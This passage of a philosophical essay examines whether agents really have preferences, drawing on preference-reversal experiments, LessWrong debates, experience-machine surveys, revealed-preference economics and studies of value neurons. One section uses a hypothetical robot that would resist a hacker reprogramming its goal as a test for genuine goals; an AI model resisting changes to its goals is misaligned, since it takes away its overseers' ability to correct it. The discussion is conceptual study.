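But people don't usually defend their mistakes once somebody has pointed them out, and some of the students did. The experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 who had played for money, and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. To the rest, the experimenter described a "money pump", a series of trades that their answers imply they should accept but that would leave them poorer. Suppose someone prefers to play the safe bet above but values it at $3.88, and values the long shot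 at $7.50. The experimenter sells them the long shot for $7.50, swaps it for the safe bet, which they prefer, and buys that back for $3.88. They have lost $3.62 and own neither bet, and the trades can be repeated. Three students changed an answer only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to change anything, and insisted that their answers showed how they really felt about the bets.

The psychologists thought that people handle the same information differently when choosing and when pricing. When people price an attractive bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not by enough. When they choose, they have no such starting point. The experiment with buying prices supports this explanation. The more the long shot's possible loss exceeded the safe bet's, the more often people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but this difference had no comparable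 effect on prices. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio had almost no relation to their choices.

One student suggested that he had priced the long shot differently because there was no other bet to compare it with. Researchers later tested a similar idea by leaving a second bet on the screen while people named their prices, but the reversals were about as common as before.

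### What the reversals leave standing

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people consult a complete, stored ranking for every decision, but much weaker evidence against preferences. The psychologists deliberately paired bets with nearly the same average payoff, and people who give conflicting rankings of two such bets may still rank either of them above a guaranteed loss. Preferences can cover some pairs of options and not others. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves assumed that people have an underlying system of values. They thought the shortcuts people use may not adequately reflect it, and they didn't conclude that their players had no preferences.

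Preferences may also depend on context. Perhaps a student prefers the safe bet as something to play and the long shot as something to sell. But if every detail of the situation can count as context, any action fits some preference. One could say that the robot prefers to shoot blue things, except when it is wearing a lens, when it prefers to shoot yellow ones. Alexander's complaint about overfitting is fair against preferences like that. A context-dependent preference is worth believing in only if it helps predict new cases, as the difference between choosing and pricing did when the psychologists moved from testing students to testing casino players.

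They had predicted that difference, though, from a theory about how people handle probabilities and sums of money, whereas a theory of stable preferences would have predicted no reversals. An eliminativist needs this kind of success, in which an account of the mechanism does better than an account in terms of preferences. But the theory also relies on preferences, because it assumes that people would rather win $16 than $4 and would rather not lose $2. Without that assumption, people would have no reason to start from the amount to win when they price a bet they like, or to be put off choosing a bet by a larger possible loss.

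Alexander suggests that preferences are tendencies in reflective equilibrium. This fits the six students in the interviews who readily changed their answers, since they seem to have moved towards a consistent ranking once they thought about it. It fits less well for the two who refused, because they had also thought about it and kept both rankings. The suggestion also makes preferences rarer than most people would accept, since a cat can't reflect on its love of the warm chair and Mia has probably never reflected on tea.

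### Would a real goal defend itself?

In another post in the series, Alexander contrasted a dieter's urge to eat a cookie, which he called a mere tendency, with a boy's ambition to become an astronaut, which he thought behaves to some degree like a genuine preference. He tested the difference with imaginary buttons. The dieter would feel no urge to press a button that teleported a cookie from the shop to his stomach, and would happily press one that removed the temptation. The boy would press a button that made him an astronaut, but would avoid one that removed his ambition, because then he would never become one. If someone distracted him and he missed the deadline to apply, he would be angry later.

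He had used a similar criterion in the comments on his robot post. A robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because it would foresee that the change would let more terrorists survive. The blue-minimising robot lets anyone put a lens over its camera, so by this criterion it has no goal.

Human urges don't divide so neatly. One commenter pointed out that a person who craves heroin may invent new ways to get it, yet be glad to lose the craving. Like the boy with his ambition, this person keeps pursuing heroin through many changes of circumstance, but would press the button that removes the desire. Another commenter hated procrastinating but avoided techniques to prevent it for fear that they might work. That urge does seem to make the person resist losing it, although they would rather be without it. Alexander conceded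 in the discussion that his model was too simple.

The criterion is also too strict, because people can prefer something without minding if the preference changes. Suppose a pill would make Mia enjoy coffee as much as she now enjoys tea, and lose her taste for tea. If coffee is cheaper, she may well take it, because she wants a drink she enjoys and would still have one. But she would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her daughter's safety, because it would put her daughter in more danger. Whether people defend a preference therefore depends on what the preference is for. It also depends on whether they understand the threat, which a cat given such a pill would not.

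The criterion can also be too lenient. An engineer could add a line to the robot's program telling it to shoot anything that comes close to its camera. The robot would then prevent people from fitting a lens, but it would still just be running its program and would have no more of a goal than before. The reason a system resists matters, particularly whether it would also resist a threat its makers had not thought of. Researchers have tried to make this kind of difference precise by proposing formal tests for goals.

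### Can a disposition explain anything?

Alexander's remark about dinner raises a more general difficulty. If "he prefers to eat at six" only sums up seven dinners at six, it can't explain them. Explaining the dinners by that preference may be no better than saying that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, as a student doctor does in a play by Molière.

A preference is more than a summary of behaviour. Three men might all eat at six every evening for a week, the first because his canteen serves only then, the second because his wife cooks at that time, and the third because he prefers it. If each went on holiday alone to a town where the restaurants stay open all evening, only the third would have any particular reason to eat at six. Saying that he prefers six is therefore a claim about dinners he has not yet eaten, and it rules out other explanations of those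 he has. Similarly, saying that a glass broke because it was fragile is informative to someone who suspected that it had been hit with a hammer.

Something in the man must still make him eat at six. It could be a habit, hunger that arrives on schedule, or the discovery that he sleeps badly after a late meal. An eliminativist can say that this cause fully explains his behaviour, and that "preference" is just a name for its effects. But as one commenter told Alexander, something may exist only at a high level of description and still be real.

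The robot has dispositions too, such as shooting at whatever registers as blue. This disposition explains its shots better than a wish for less blue in the world, since it correctly predicts what will happen with the hologram and the lens. But it connects one kind of signal with one kind of action. If the man who prefers to eat at six learns that he has a meeting at half past five, he may move the meeting, cook in advance or ask a friend to order for him. These actions have little in common except that he expects each to get him dinner on time, and a list of his past behaviours might include none of them. An eliminativist could add a rule that he does whatever he thinks will get him dinner at six, unless something matters more to him, but that is roughly what people mean when they say he prefers to eat at six.

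## Can preferences be denied while beliefs and knowledge are kept?

A man who moves a meeting so that he can eat at six must both know when the meeting is and want his dinner on time. Eby thought that people can know things about the world but can't have preferences about it. He reasoned that a mind is like a closed box that contains only a model of the world, not the world itself.

### The closed box

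When someone compares two outcomes, they are comparing two situations they have imagined. They can't inspect the outcomes themselves, most of which haven't happened. Part of their mental model is labelled "reality", but it is still part of the model. Eby concluded that preferences are relations between parts of a model, and that people who say they care how things actually are have confused the label with reality itself.

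Eby also argued that "aboutness", the relation by which a thought concerns something beyond itself, needs a third party. If Mia's wish for her daughter's safety is about her daughter, it links Mia's model to a real child. Eby argued that Mia can't state this link within her own model, because the model would then have to contain the real child. An onlooker can state it, since the onlooker's model has one part for Mia and another for her daughter, but then the link exists only in the onlooker's model.

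Nesov objected that Newton's law of gravitation describes the Earth's orbit even when it is written on a sheet of paper on the Earth. Eby answered that the paper isn't about the planets until a reader connects the two. Even if Eby was right about paper, a model can include a statement of its relation to a thing without containing the thing. For example, a tourist map can have the words "This map shows London" printed on it, and they are true if it does.

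Requiring a third party also leads to a regress. To connect Mia's thought with her daughter, the onlooker has to think about Mia and her daughter. If thinking about something always requires an onlooker, this onlooker needs another, and so on without end. If anyone in the series can think about a child unaided, there is no reason why it can't be Mia.

Eby also said that preferences are really about experience. But if all aboutness comes from onlookers, Mia's preferences are no more about her experience than about her daughter. To single out experience, he needed to show that people evaluate only how things will feel to them.

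### A sister on Mars

One commenter imagined a choice offered by Omega, a powerful being in many LessWrong puzzles. Either the commenter's sister lives well on Mars and he never hears from her again, or Omega kills her and a chatbot with no feelings imitates her in happy weekly conversations. In both cases, Omega erases his memory of choosing. He said he would pick Mars without hesitation, although the chatbot would give him a more pleasant life.

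Eby replied that the thought of choosing the chatbot hurts immediately, and that this pain outweighs the milder pain of losing contact. A commenter on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* offered a similar defence. People who say they would die for others may enjoy thinking of themselves as that sort of person, and if they ever did it, it might be because betraying that self-image seemed worse than death.

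These explanations appeal to what the person feels while choosing rather than what he will experience afterwards. No example could refute them, because every choice comes with some feeling. But the feeling itself needs explaining. If the man judged futures only by what they would be like for him, he should find the thought of the chatbot more attractive. Instead, that thought hurts him because his sister is dead in that future.

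The difference between caring about experience and caring about the world can be written down. Suppose an agent has evidence s and is considering an action a, which could lead to various worlds w. It might score the action by the experiences e(w) that it would have in each world:

E(a) = Σ P(w | a, s) × v(e(w))

Or it might score the action by the worlds themselves, as it pictures them:

U(a) = Σ P(w | a, s) × u(w)

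Here Σ means adding up over all the worlds, v assigns values to experiences, and u assigns values to worlds. To take invented numbers, if Omega keeps its word, the man might value the experience of a life without news of his sister at 4 and that of a life with the chatbot at 7. He might value the world where she lives at 9 and the world where she dies at 1. An agent that uses E chooses the chatbot, and one that uses U chooses Mars. Both do all their calculating inside the box, from the same evidence. Eby's argument shows that an evaluation always uses a model, but it doesn't show what the evaluation is about.

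Another commenter on the same post argued that an agent has nothing to go on except sense data, so even a ranking of worlds is a function of sense data. That is true, and it is why s appears in both formulas. But a doctor's diagnoses also depend entirely on what she sees, hears and measures, and they are still about the patient. When she treats a fever, she is trying to change the patient's condition rather than the thermometer reading.

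A candle can satisfy the thermostat without warming the room. The post's comments include a similar test for people. Your best friend is dying, and you can give him a pill that cures him but leaves you convinced for life that he died. Or you can take a pill yourself, after which he dies but you believe he is well and living on another planet, and you occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. The commenter presumed that you would cure your friend. Nobody counted the answers, and the noble answer is easy to give when the choice is hypothetical, but many people would surely mean it.

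Eby also complained that if the man with the sister cared about her actual life, he would have asked Omega whether she would rather die than be stranded on Mars. The man replied that he had assumed she would find life there worth living, and that he would choose differently if she wouldn't. Eby's advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his theory. He was contrasting someone who cares about his sister with someone who cares about feeling that he has done the right thing. If all preferences concern only experience, everyone is in the second group. Eby did say that asking wouldn't make the preference about her, though he still thought it better than not asking.

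### A spouse who cheats undetected

Another commenter tried a case closer to ordinary life, and ranked four possibilities from best to worst:

1. My spouse never cheats, and I believe that.
2. My spouse cheats, and I find out.
3. My spouse cheats, and I believe that it never happens.
4. My spouse never cheats, but I believe that it happens.

The commenter would rather find out than remain happily deceived, so the ranking depends on the facts as well as on beliefs. Eby answered that anyone who imagines being deceived is really imagining finding out, because a successfully deceived person wouldn't know. That person would behave exactly as if their spouse were faithful, so he thought the distinction made no difference.

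The commenter replied that one can imagine being deceived while understanding perfectly well that one wouldn't notice. The ranking also affects behaviour before anybody has been successfully deceived, because someone who is unsure will look for more information. Suppose the four possibilities are worth 10, 4, 2 and 0, and the chance of cheating is one half. Someone who investigates will learn the truth, and someone who doesn't will go back to trusting their spouse. Then

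investigating is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7

not investigating is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6

so the commenter investigates. For someone who cares only about experience, undetected cheating is as good as fidelity. Not investigating is then worth 10 and investigating still 7, so this person leaves the matter alone.

Real doubts are harder to interpret because they are unpleasant, and a person might investigate only to end them. A drug that restored trust regardless of the truth would separate this motive from the desire to know. Someone who only wanted peace of mind would take the drug, while the commenter's ranking implies refusing it and choosing a detective instead.

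Eby next argued that plenty of people like being deceived. Men pay women to act out fantasies, and a character in the film *The Matrix* asks to return to a simulated life and forget that it is simulated. Since the preference for truth isn't universal, he said, it must belong to the map. But another commenter pointed out that nobody had claimed it was universal. If even some people care about the facts, preferences can concern more than experience.

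### Would you unplug?

Eby also appealed to experiments. He said, without naming the study, that philosophers had found that people's willingness to live in a fantasy world they took for real depended heavily on whether they were already living in it, how much their experience would change, and whether their friends and family were there too. The first two factors match an experiment by Felipe De Brigard, published in 2010 as *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, but his stories did not separately vary whether friends were in the machine. Eby was writing in 2009, so if he meant this study, he knew it from an earlier version or a report.

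De Brigard started from a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked without them knowing the experiences were artificial. He expected most readers to refuse to plug in, and took this to show that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

De Brigard reversed the question. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine by mistake, and that they could now leave. He told some students nothing about their real life, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is virtual.

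He didn't put Nozick's original question to his students, but later researchers asked it, including Dan Weijers in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Weijers also asked students to decide for a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine and had enjoyed that half more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports Weijers's result and those of Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, who used a shorter version of Nozick's story.

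| Question | Researchers | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Would you plug in? | Weijers | 84% |
| Would you plug in? (shorter version) | Hindriks and Douven | 71% |
| Would you unplug, knowing nothing about your real life? | De Brigard | 54% |
| Would you unplug if you were really in prison? | De Brigard | 13% |
| Would you unplug if you were really a rich artist? | De Brigard | 50% |
| Should a stranger choose reality, after half a life in the machine? | Weijers | 45% |

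De Brigard's groups were small, and the 13 per cent who chose prison were three students out of 24. In 2011 Basil Smith criticised the study for its small groups and for saying little about its procedure. He also thought it treated relationships unevenly, since people who unplug may lose everyone they know. The results for Nozick's own question have problems too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of Weijers's participants who refused to plug in gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, such as fear that the machine would break down.

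Even so, the answers vary enough to support part of what Eby said. The wish to live in the real world is weaker than many philosophers assumed, and it depends on how the question is worded. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life.

But the experiments don't support Eby's claim that preferences concern only experience. Half of the students in the Monaco group chose the life they knew over what sounds like a richer one, and an attachment to a familiar life isn't a desire for the best available experiences. If some stayed for their friends' sake, they cared about more than their own experiences. The three who chose prison presumably didn't expect to enjoy it. And in Weijers' test, 45 per cent wanted reality for a stranger, although they would never experience either of his possible lives.

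A more direct test would compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one simulated. Richard Rowland asked people to choose between two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, and over 90 per cent chose the real one. But he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, which is what someone who cares only about experience would have said.

### Is knowledge only of the map?

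Nesov asked Eby whether knowledge is also only about the map and, if not, how it differs from preferences. When Mia believes there is milk in the fridge, she relies only on her model of the fridge. If that prevents her from having preferences about the fridge, it should also prevent her from knowing anything about it.

Eby answered that any knowledge of the world could in principle be put into mechanical form, with no human involved, but that mechanical systems have only behaviour, not preferences. Suppose a warehouse robot stores a map of the shelves and updates it whenever its camera shows that a box has moved. Eby could call this mechanised knowledge. Engineers can also give the robot a ranking of possible arrangements and have it move boxes until the shelves match the best arrangement it can reach. Eby would call this mere behaviour, but someone could just as easily say that the map is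 mere computer memory and that the robot knows nothing.

He might defend the distinction by saying that a map can be accurate or inaccurate, while a ranking can't. Elizabeth Anscombe described a similar difference in *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he should correct the list, whereas if the shopper's doesn't match, he should change what is in the basket. Beliefs should fit the world, and people try to make the world fit their preferences. But machines can also have this difference. The robot changes its map when the map doesn't match the shelves, and moves boxes when the shelves aren't in the arrangement it ranks highest.

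Eby described knowledge as a model that corresponds in shape to part of the world, but he had also used the rock and the moon to argue that resemblance isn't enough for aboutness. Resemblance isn't enough for the robot's map either, since the map might match the shelves of a dozen identical warehouses. It is a map of this warehouse because it changes when these shelves change. In Nesov's agent the connection runs the other way, because the agent acts to make the world match its preferences. If the first kind of connection can make the robot's map about the shelves, the second can make its ranking about them. Eby accepted Nesov's description but denied that it amounted to aboutness, and if he was right, the robot's map isn't about the shelves either.

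A commenter on Alexander's series about the blue-minimising robot saw the same problem. He argued that if people don't really have goals, and it is only convenient to pretend they do, the same doubt applies to their beliefs. He had been trying to find out the truth about the robot, which requires both beliefs and a goal. He suggested that we should discard any technical test for having goals that human beings fail.

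### Giving up both

The philosopher Paul Churchland treated belief and desire alike and rejected both. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he argued that our everyday talk of what people believe, want and fear is a theory of behaviour, and probably a false one. His reasons were that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how someone catches a ball on the run, that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and that it fits badly with the rest of science. He expected neuroscience to replace it, much as chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released.

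Unlike Eby, Churchland was predicting what science would find. He would be wrong if neuroscientists found states that function roughly as beliefs and desires do. The failures he listed are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a theory of why people open fridges needn't explain why they sleep. But since he rejected beliefs as well as desires, he didn't have to justify keeping knowledge while denying preferences.

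Lynne Rudder Baker objected in *Saving Belief* (1987) that the view that there are no beliefs undermines itself, a threat she called cognitive suicide. If there are no beliefs, nobody believes that there are none, and nobody has accepted the view for good reasons. It is also hard to see how anyone could assert it, since a person who asserts a sentence, unlike a parrot repeating it, normally means something by it and intends others to understand.

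The Churchlands (Paul and his wife Patricia, also a philosopher) replied that Baker's argument begs the question, and compared it to a defence of vitalism, the old theory that living things contain a vital spirit. A vitalist might argue that anyone who denies that vital spirit exists must have none, and is therefore dead and can't be making a claim. This argument fails because it relies on the vitalist's own account of being alive. In the same way, they said, Baker assumed that assertion requires belief, when a better theory might explain assertion in other terms.

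The comparison shows that Churchland hasn't contradicted himself, but his view still depends on a theory that explains assertion, evidence and error without appealing to beliefs. Biologists eventually explained life without appealing to vital spirit, but nobody has yet produced an equally good theory of assertion, evidence and error without beliefs.

Eby can't use the same reply, because he never proposed to give up the idea of error. He said people are deluded about their preferences and mistake the map for the territory. A map can be wrong only if it is a map of something. So if people are mistaken about their own minds, their thoughts must be about those minds, even without an onlooker to make them so. Eby then has no reason left to deny that a wish can be about a sister on Mars.

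## Is a preference a pattern of choice or a state of mind?

A man's wish about his sister on Mars must still be something, perhaps a state of his mind or a pattern in what he does. Economists have argued on and off since the end of the nineteenth century about which of these a preference is, and philosophers have joined them. The meaning of Eby's sentence depends on the answer. If preferences are patterns of behaviour, someone can agree that reality has behaviours and conclude that it has preferences too. Anyone who thinks preferences are states of mind has to disagree with Eby or accept that people lack a kind of state they seem to have.

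### From choices to a ranking

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from what people choose instead of from utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure. He needed one rule of consistency, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this rule, someone who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available.

Suppose a café offers Mia two drinks at a time. Here is what she might pick in two different weeks:

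| On offer | Steady week | Circular week |
|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | Tea | Tea |
| Coffee or juice | Coffee | Coffee |
| Tea or juice | Tea | Juice |

The steady week gives a ranking, with tea above coffee and coffee above juice. An economist can use it to predict that Mia will take tea if the café offers all three. The circular week gives no ranking, because tea would have to come above coffee, coffee above juice, and juice above tea. Yet she hasn't broken the weak axiom, since she has faced each pair only once. She will break it once she chooses from all three drinks, whichever she takes. If she takes tea, for example, she passes over juice, which she earlier picked over tea.

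In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a stronger condition, which rules out circles of any length. The philosopher Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024) that Houthakker's result let economists draw the same conclusions about what consumers buy whether they started from choices or from preferences. Sydney Afriat later showed how to construct a utility function from a limited record of choices, although revealed preference theory had begun as an attempt to get rid of utility.

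Economists can use these methods without taking a view on what preferences are. Beck distinguishes the methods from the claim that economists should accept only choices as evidence, and from the claim that preferences are nothing but patterns of choice. Only the last of these conflicts with the idea that a preference is a state of mind.

It is unclear how to interpret Mia's circular week. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson thought that if one stick were longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would no longer know what "longer" meant, and he thought the same of "preferred to". But each of Mia's three choices makes sense by itself, and she could prefer tea to coffee without ranking all drinks in a single order.

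### Two men in one pizzeria

Tony and Vincent are both having dinner at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony would rather be at Pizza Vesuvio, which he believes is closed tonight. Francesco Guala (2019) uses this example in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* to show that people with opposite preferences can make the same choice, because choices also depend on beliefs.

To take invented numbers, suppose Tony values dinner at Vesuvio at 10, dinner at Bella Napoli at 6, and a wasted walk to a closed restaurant at 0. If he thinks that Vesuvio is open with probability q, walking there is worth 10q, so he goes only if q is greater than 0.6. A man who values Vesuvio at 5 and knows that it is open will also choose Bella Napoli. If both men value a wasted walk at 0, someone who sees either of them at Bella Napoli can infer only that

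q × u(Vesuvio) ≤ u(Bella Napoli)

The left side may be small because the man doubts that Vesuvio is open or because he doesn't much like it.

We could infer Tony's preference from his choice if we knew his beliefs. But an economist who defines preferences by choices alone must define beliefs by choices too, and inferring beliefs from choices requires knowing the preferences. Suppose we offer Tony a choice between £10 if Vesuvio is open and £10 if a coin lands heads. If he picks the coin, he presumably thinks Vesuvio is more likely to be closed than open. But this assumes that he wants the money, and wants it equally in both cases. Samuelson could ignore the difficulty because his theory was about shoppers who know everything relevant about the goods.

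### Everything that matters to the chooser

The philosopher Daniel Hausman concluded that preferences are states of mind that combine with beliefs to cause choices. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) he called them total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank one option against another, and subjective because they belong to a particular person and depend on how that person understands the options. They are total because they cover everything that influences the choice, apart from beliefs and limits on what is possible.

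Suppose Mia would enjoy the last tea bag but leaves it for a guest. Most people would say she preferred the tea and was being polite. In Hausman's sense she preferred to leave it, because her overall evaluation of the options includes politeness.

Hausman thought economists already treat preferences as states of mind, whatever they say about them. For instance, an economist explains a vote by the voter's preferences about who wins, although no single voter chooses the winner. Past votes between two candidates help predict a vote between two new ones only if they show which policies and personalities the voter likes.

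Hausman regarded the complete ranking that his definition seems to require as an idealisation, which is close enough to the truth when someone is choosing between, say, four cars. Nobody has weighed every possible option against every other, and he agreed that doing so would be a remarkable intellectual achievement. A total evaluation also doesn't have to be careful, because it can rest on a whim.

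But if preferences are defined to include whatever moves people to choose, then nobody with true beliefs ever chooses against their preferences, and "she took it because she preferred it" explains little about a single choice. Beck accepts this but argues that preferences explain large sets of choices much better, because a ranking that fits all of them rules out many ways the person might have been deciding.

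Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, also argue that preferences are states as real as electrons and other things that scientists can't observe directly. They are sympathetic to functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. On this view, a preference is whatever state motivates a person's choices, whether it consists of neurons or something else.

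### Coffee on an ordinary morning

Johanna Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the preferences in decision theorists' models are not states of mind. In her main example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available each time. Her flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day.

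Suppose a woman chooses coffee on ordinary mornings and tea before important meetings. A decision theorist can't say that she prefers coffee to tea and also tea to coffee. Nor is she indifferent, because each morning she would have made the same choice even if she had needed to search for that drink. The theorist therefore has to define the options in more detail, such as "coffee on an ordinary morning" and "tea before an important meeting". To cover other mornings, the options may also have to specify how good the tea is, whether the milk is running out, and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

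Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes to options described in such detail. They want things like a pleasant taste or steady nerves, and when these wants conflict, they may simply choose. She thinks the preferences in the model summarise such choices, and that an economist can use the summary to infer the simpler wants behind them.

This reading also lets economists leave open how people decide. Some choices come from habit or impulse, others from a sense of duty or long deliberation. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If preferences are patterns of choice, one theory covers every creature that chooses consistently. Beck replies that functionalists have the same advantage, since they too can say that a preference exists without knowing how it works.

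Hausman replied to the coffee example that actual choices are no more detailed than wants. Thoma just drank coffee one day and tea the next. An economist who has listed every circumstance that seems to matter will still be surprised when Thoma has a sore throat and drinks tea on a day without meetings. So the detailed options are an idealisation on either reading, and they don't favour the behavioural one.

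The two men in the pizzeria are a harder problem for Thoma. In an earlier paper, *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Thoma accepts that economists must take some account of beliefs, but only when they describe the options. On this view, Tony chose "Bella Napoli when Vesuvio is closed" and Vincent chose "Bella Napoli when both are open", so their choices no longer suggest that they have the same preferences. Hausman found it awkward that two men eating in the same restaurant would count as having made different choices, and that nobody could see the difference by watching them.

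Beck objects that economists bring wants back in when they decide which beliefs to include. Thoma's rule is to include a feature if the person would choose differently without it. Mia believes her tea is hot and the cup is blue. She would switch to coffee if she thought the tea was cold, but not if she thought the cup was green. The obvious explanation is that she cares about the heat and not the colour, so applying the rule amounts to finding out what she cares about. Thoma can correctly answer that the rule mentions only what Mia would choose, but this doesn't explain why the temperature affects her choice and the colour doesn't.

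### Can a choice explain itself?

If preferring tea just means choosing it, then "Mia chose tea because she prefers it" means that she chose tea because she chose tea. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation doesn't have to give a cause and can instead show how something fits into a larger pattern. Thoma cites Ian Little's similar remark from 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain, even though the mapmaker used nothing but the terrain to draw it. The map can show a walker that there is a hill behind the wood, but not why it is there. Economists often want to know why people choose as they do, and what would make them choose differently.

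Beck argues that preferences are not choices by considering what it would take to change a preference. Suppose Tom prefers coffee to tea. According to expected utility theory, he should also prefer a coin toss that might win him coffee to one that might win him tea. If somebody jogs his elbow and his hand lands on the tea, this changes which drink he picks up, but not which coin toss he would accept. A change in his preference would affect both, so it must be a change in something that underlies both choices.

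A defender of revealed preference could say that a jogged elbow isn't a choice, and that Tom's preference is the whole pattern of what he would choose, which the jolt doesn't change. This is a good reply to the example. But anything that changed the whole pattern, such as an illness that made coffee taste of soap, would have to change something in Tom. Beck asks how this position then differs from functionalism.

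### Crabs and committees

Guala thinks that a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways, given certain beliefs, and that many different mechanisms can underlie it. On this view, a preference is not itself a choice, and it is not always a mental state. Suppose Tony once had food poisoning after eating a pepperoni pizza, and has since refused pepperoni three times. The first time, the thought of it turned his stomach. The second time, he felt fine but remembered being ill and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit. Guala would say that Tony had the same preference throughout, although a different process produced each refusal.

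Other animals can have these mechanisms too. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. When laboratory mice have to work for different kinds of water, the amount they take varies predictably with the effort required. Guala counts this as evidence of real preferences, because the animals respond systematically to incentives. By the same standard, a cocaine habit that no price could change would not be a preference.

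He also attributes preferences to groups. Suppose three members of a hiring committee rank three candidates like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Member B | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| Member C | Jones | Brown | Smith |

Suppose a three-member committee votes on two candidates at a time, and Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. A car buyer can go round in the same circle by comparing three cars, two at a time, on comfort, speed and price, and always picking the one that is better in more respects. The buyer chooses this way to save mental effort, and advice on how to compare cars might help. The committee's circle comes from its voting rule, which it would have to change.

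Guala compares preference to force in physics, which is real but comes in several kinds that need different theories. His slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". A functionalist could accept almost all of this and still call the committee's preferences mental. Guala objects that no single science of the mind is likely to explain crabs, committees and people. That is a reason to divide the work among several sciences, but it makes little difference to whether Tony has preferences. Guala and the functionalist agree that he does, and that his preferences help explain what he orders.

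### Preferences, or only the word?

Dietrich and List describe behaviourists in economics as holding that preferences are only constructs that redescribe what people do. Eby's account is very similar, since he called "preference" a label for a clump of observed and predicted tendencies. He and a behaviourist could agree about everything Mia does and would do. If preferences are patterns of this kind, Mia has them, because the pattern is in her behaviour even if the label is in an observer's head. Denying this is like saying that a team has won ten matches in a row but has no winning streak.

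Eby could reply that the behaviourist has kept only the word "preference". This is fair if preferences consist of choices people have already made, because someone who had never chosen between toast and bran flakes would have no preference between them until they picked one. But Thoma also allows for choices that people would make, which preserves much more of the ordinary idea of a preference. On this account, Mia prefers tea even while she is asleep, Tom is wrong if he thinks she would take coffee, and the lizard on the island prefers shade whether or not anybody ever sees it.

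Even this version has trouble explaining why a feeling can be evidence of a preference. In another of Guala's examples, Tony and Vince both give nothing towards a Christmas fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs, whereas Tony expects none of the neighbours to give anything and regrets that the fair won't take place. A behaviourist can distinguish the two men by what they would do if the neighbours did give. But Beck points out that someone who learned of Tony's regret could guess in advance that he would give. This is easy to explain if Tony has a state of mind that makes him both sorry now and willing to give later, but hard to explain if his preference is only a pattern of choices.

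Thoma denies only that the preferences in decision theorists' models are mental, so she can still explain the regret by saying that Tony wants the fair to happen. She explains having a cup of tea by her wish to stay calm. Beck notes that an economist who at work defines preferences as choices can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean her state of mind. So this kind of behaviourism doesn't support Eby, because its proponents use the word "preference" for choices without denying that people want things.

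If Hausman is right, however, Eby made a substantive claim that nothing in Mia both ranks tea above coffee and, together with her beliefs, leads her to take the tea. Redefining "preference" can't show whether that is true. Preference reversals are evidence against a single fixed ranking, but Hausman already regarded such a ranking as an idealisation. Eby would have to show that nothing inside people functions even roughly as an evaluation.

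## Is there anything in the brain that answers to a preference?

Neuroscientists began looking for something like this evaluation in the late 1990s, mostly by recording from monkeys' brains while the monkeys chose between rewards. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains why they expected to find it. Economists assume that a consistent chooser compares everything on one scale, and choices arise in the nervous system, so the nervous system should contain that scale.

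If Mia's preference for tea is a position on such a scale, some state of her brain should rank tea against different kinds of things, such as money or an early night. That state should change when her choices change, for instance by ranking tea lower after her third cup. If someone changed it directly, her choices should change too. A state that met only the first two conditions might be a by-product of choosing, like the noise of an engine, which rises with the car's speed but doesn't move the car.

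Alexander could look through his robot's program and find that nothing in it stood for the number of blue objects, but Mia's ranking might exist only in the joint activity of thousands of cells, rather than in a single neuron or anything like a line in a program. Finding one neuron that fires at the sight of tea would not be enough, since that neuron might only recognise tea or prepare her hand to reach for the cup.

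### One drop or four

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts. Meanwhile they recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. Suppose a monkey takes one drop of juice A over three drops of juice B, but gives up the drop of A for six of B. Then a drop of A must be worth between three and six drops of B to it. In one case the researchers put the figure at 4.1. If value grows in step with amount, then in units of juice B

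value of n drops of A = 4.1 × n

value of m drops of B = m

Two drops of A are then worth 8.2 drops of B. A cell that tracks the value of whatever the monkey picks should respond more to two drops of A than to five drops of B, even though five drops contain more liquid.

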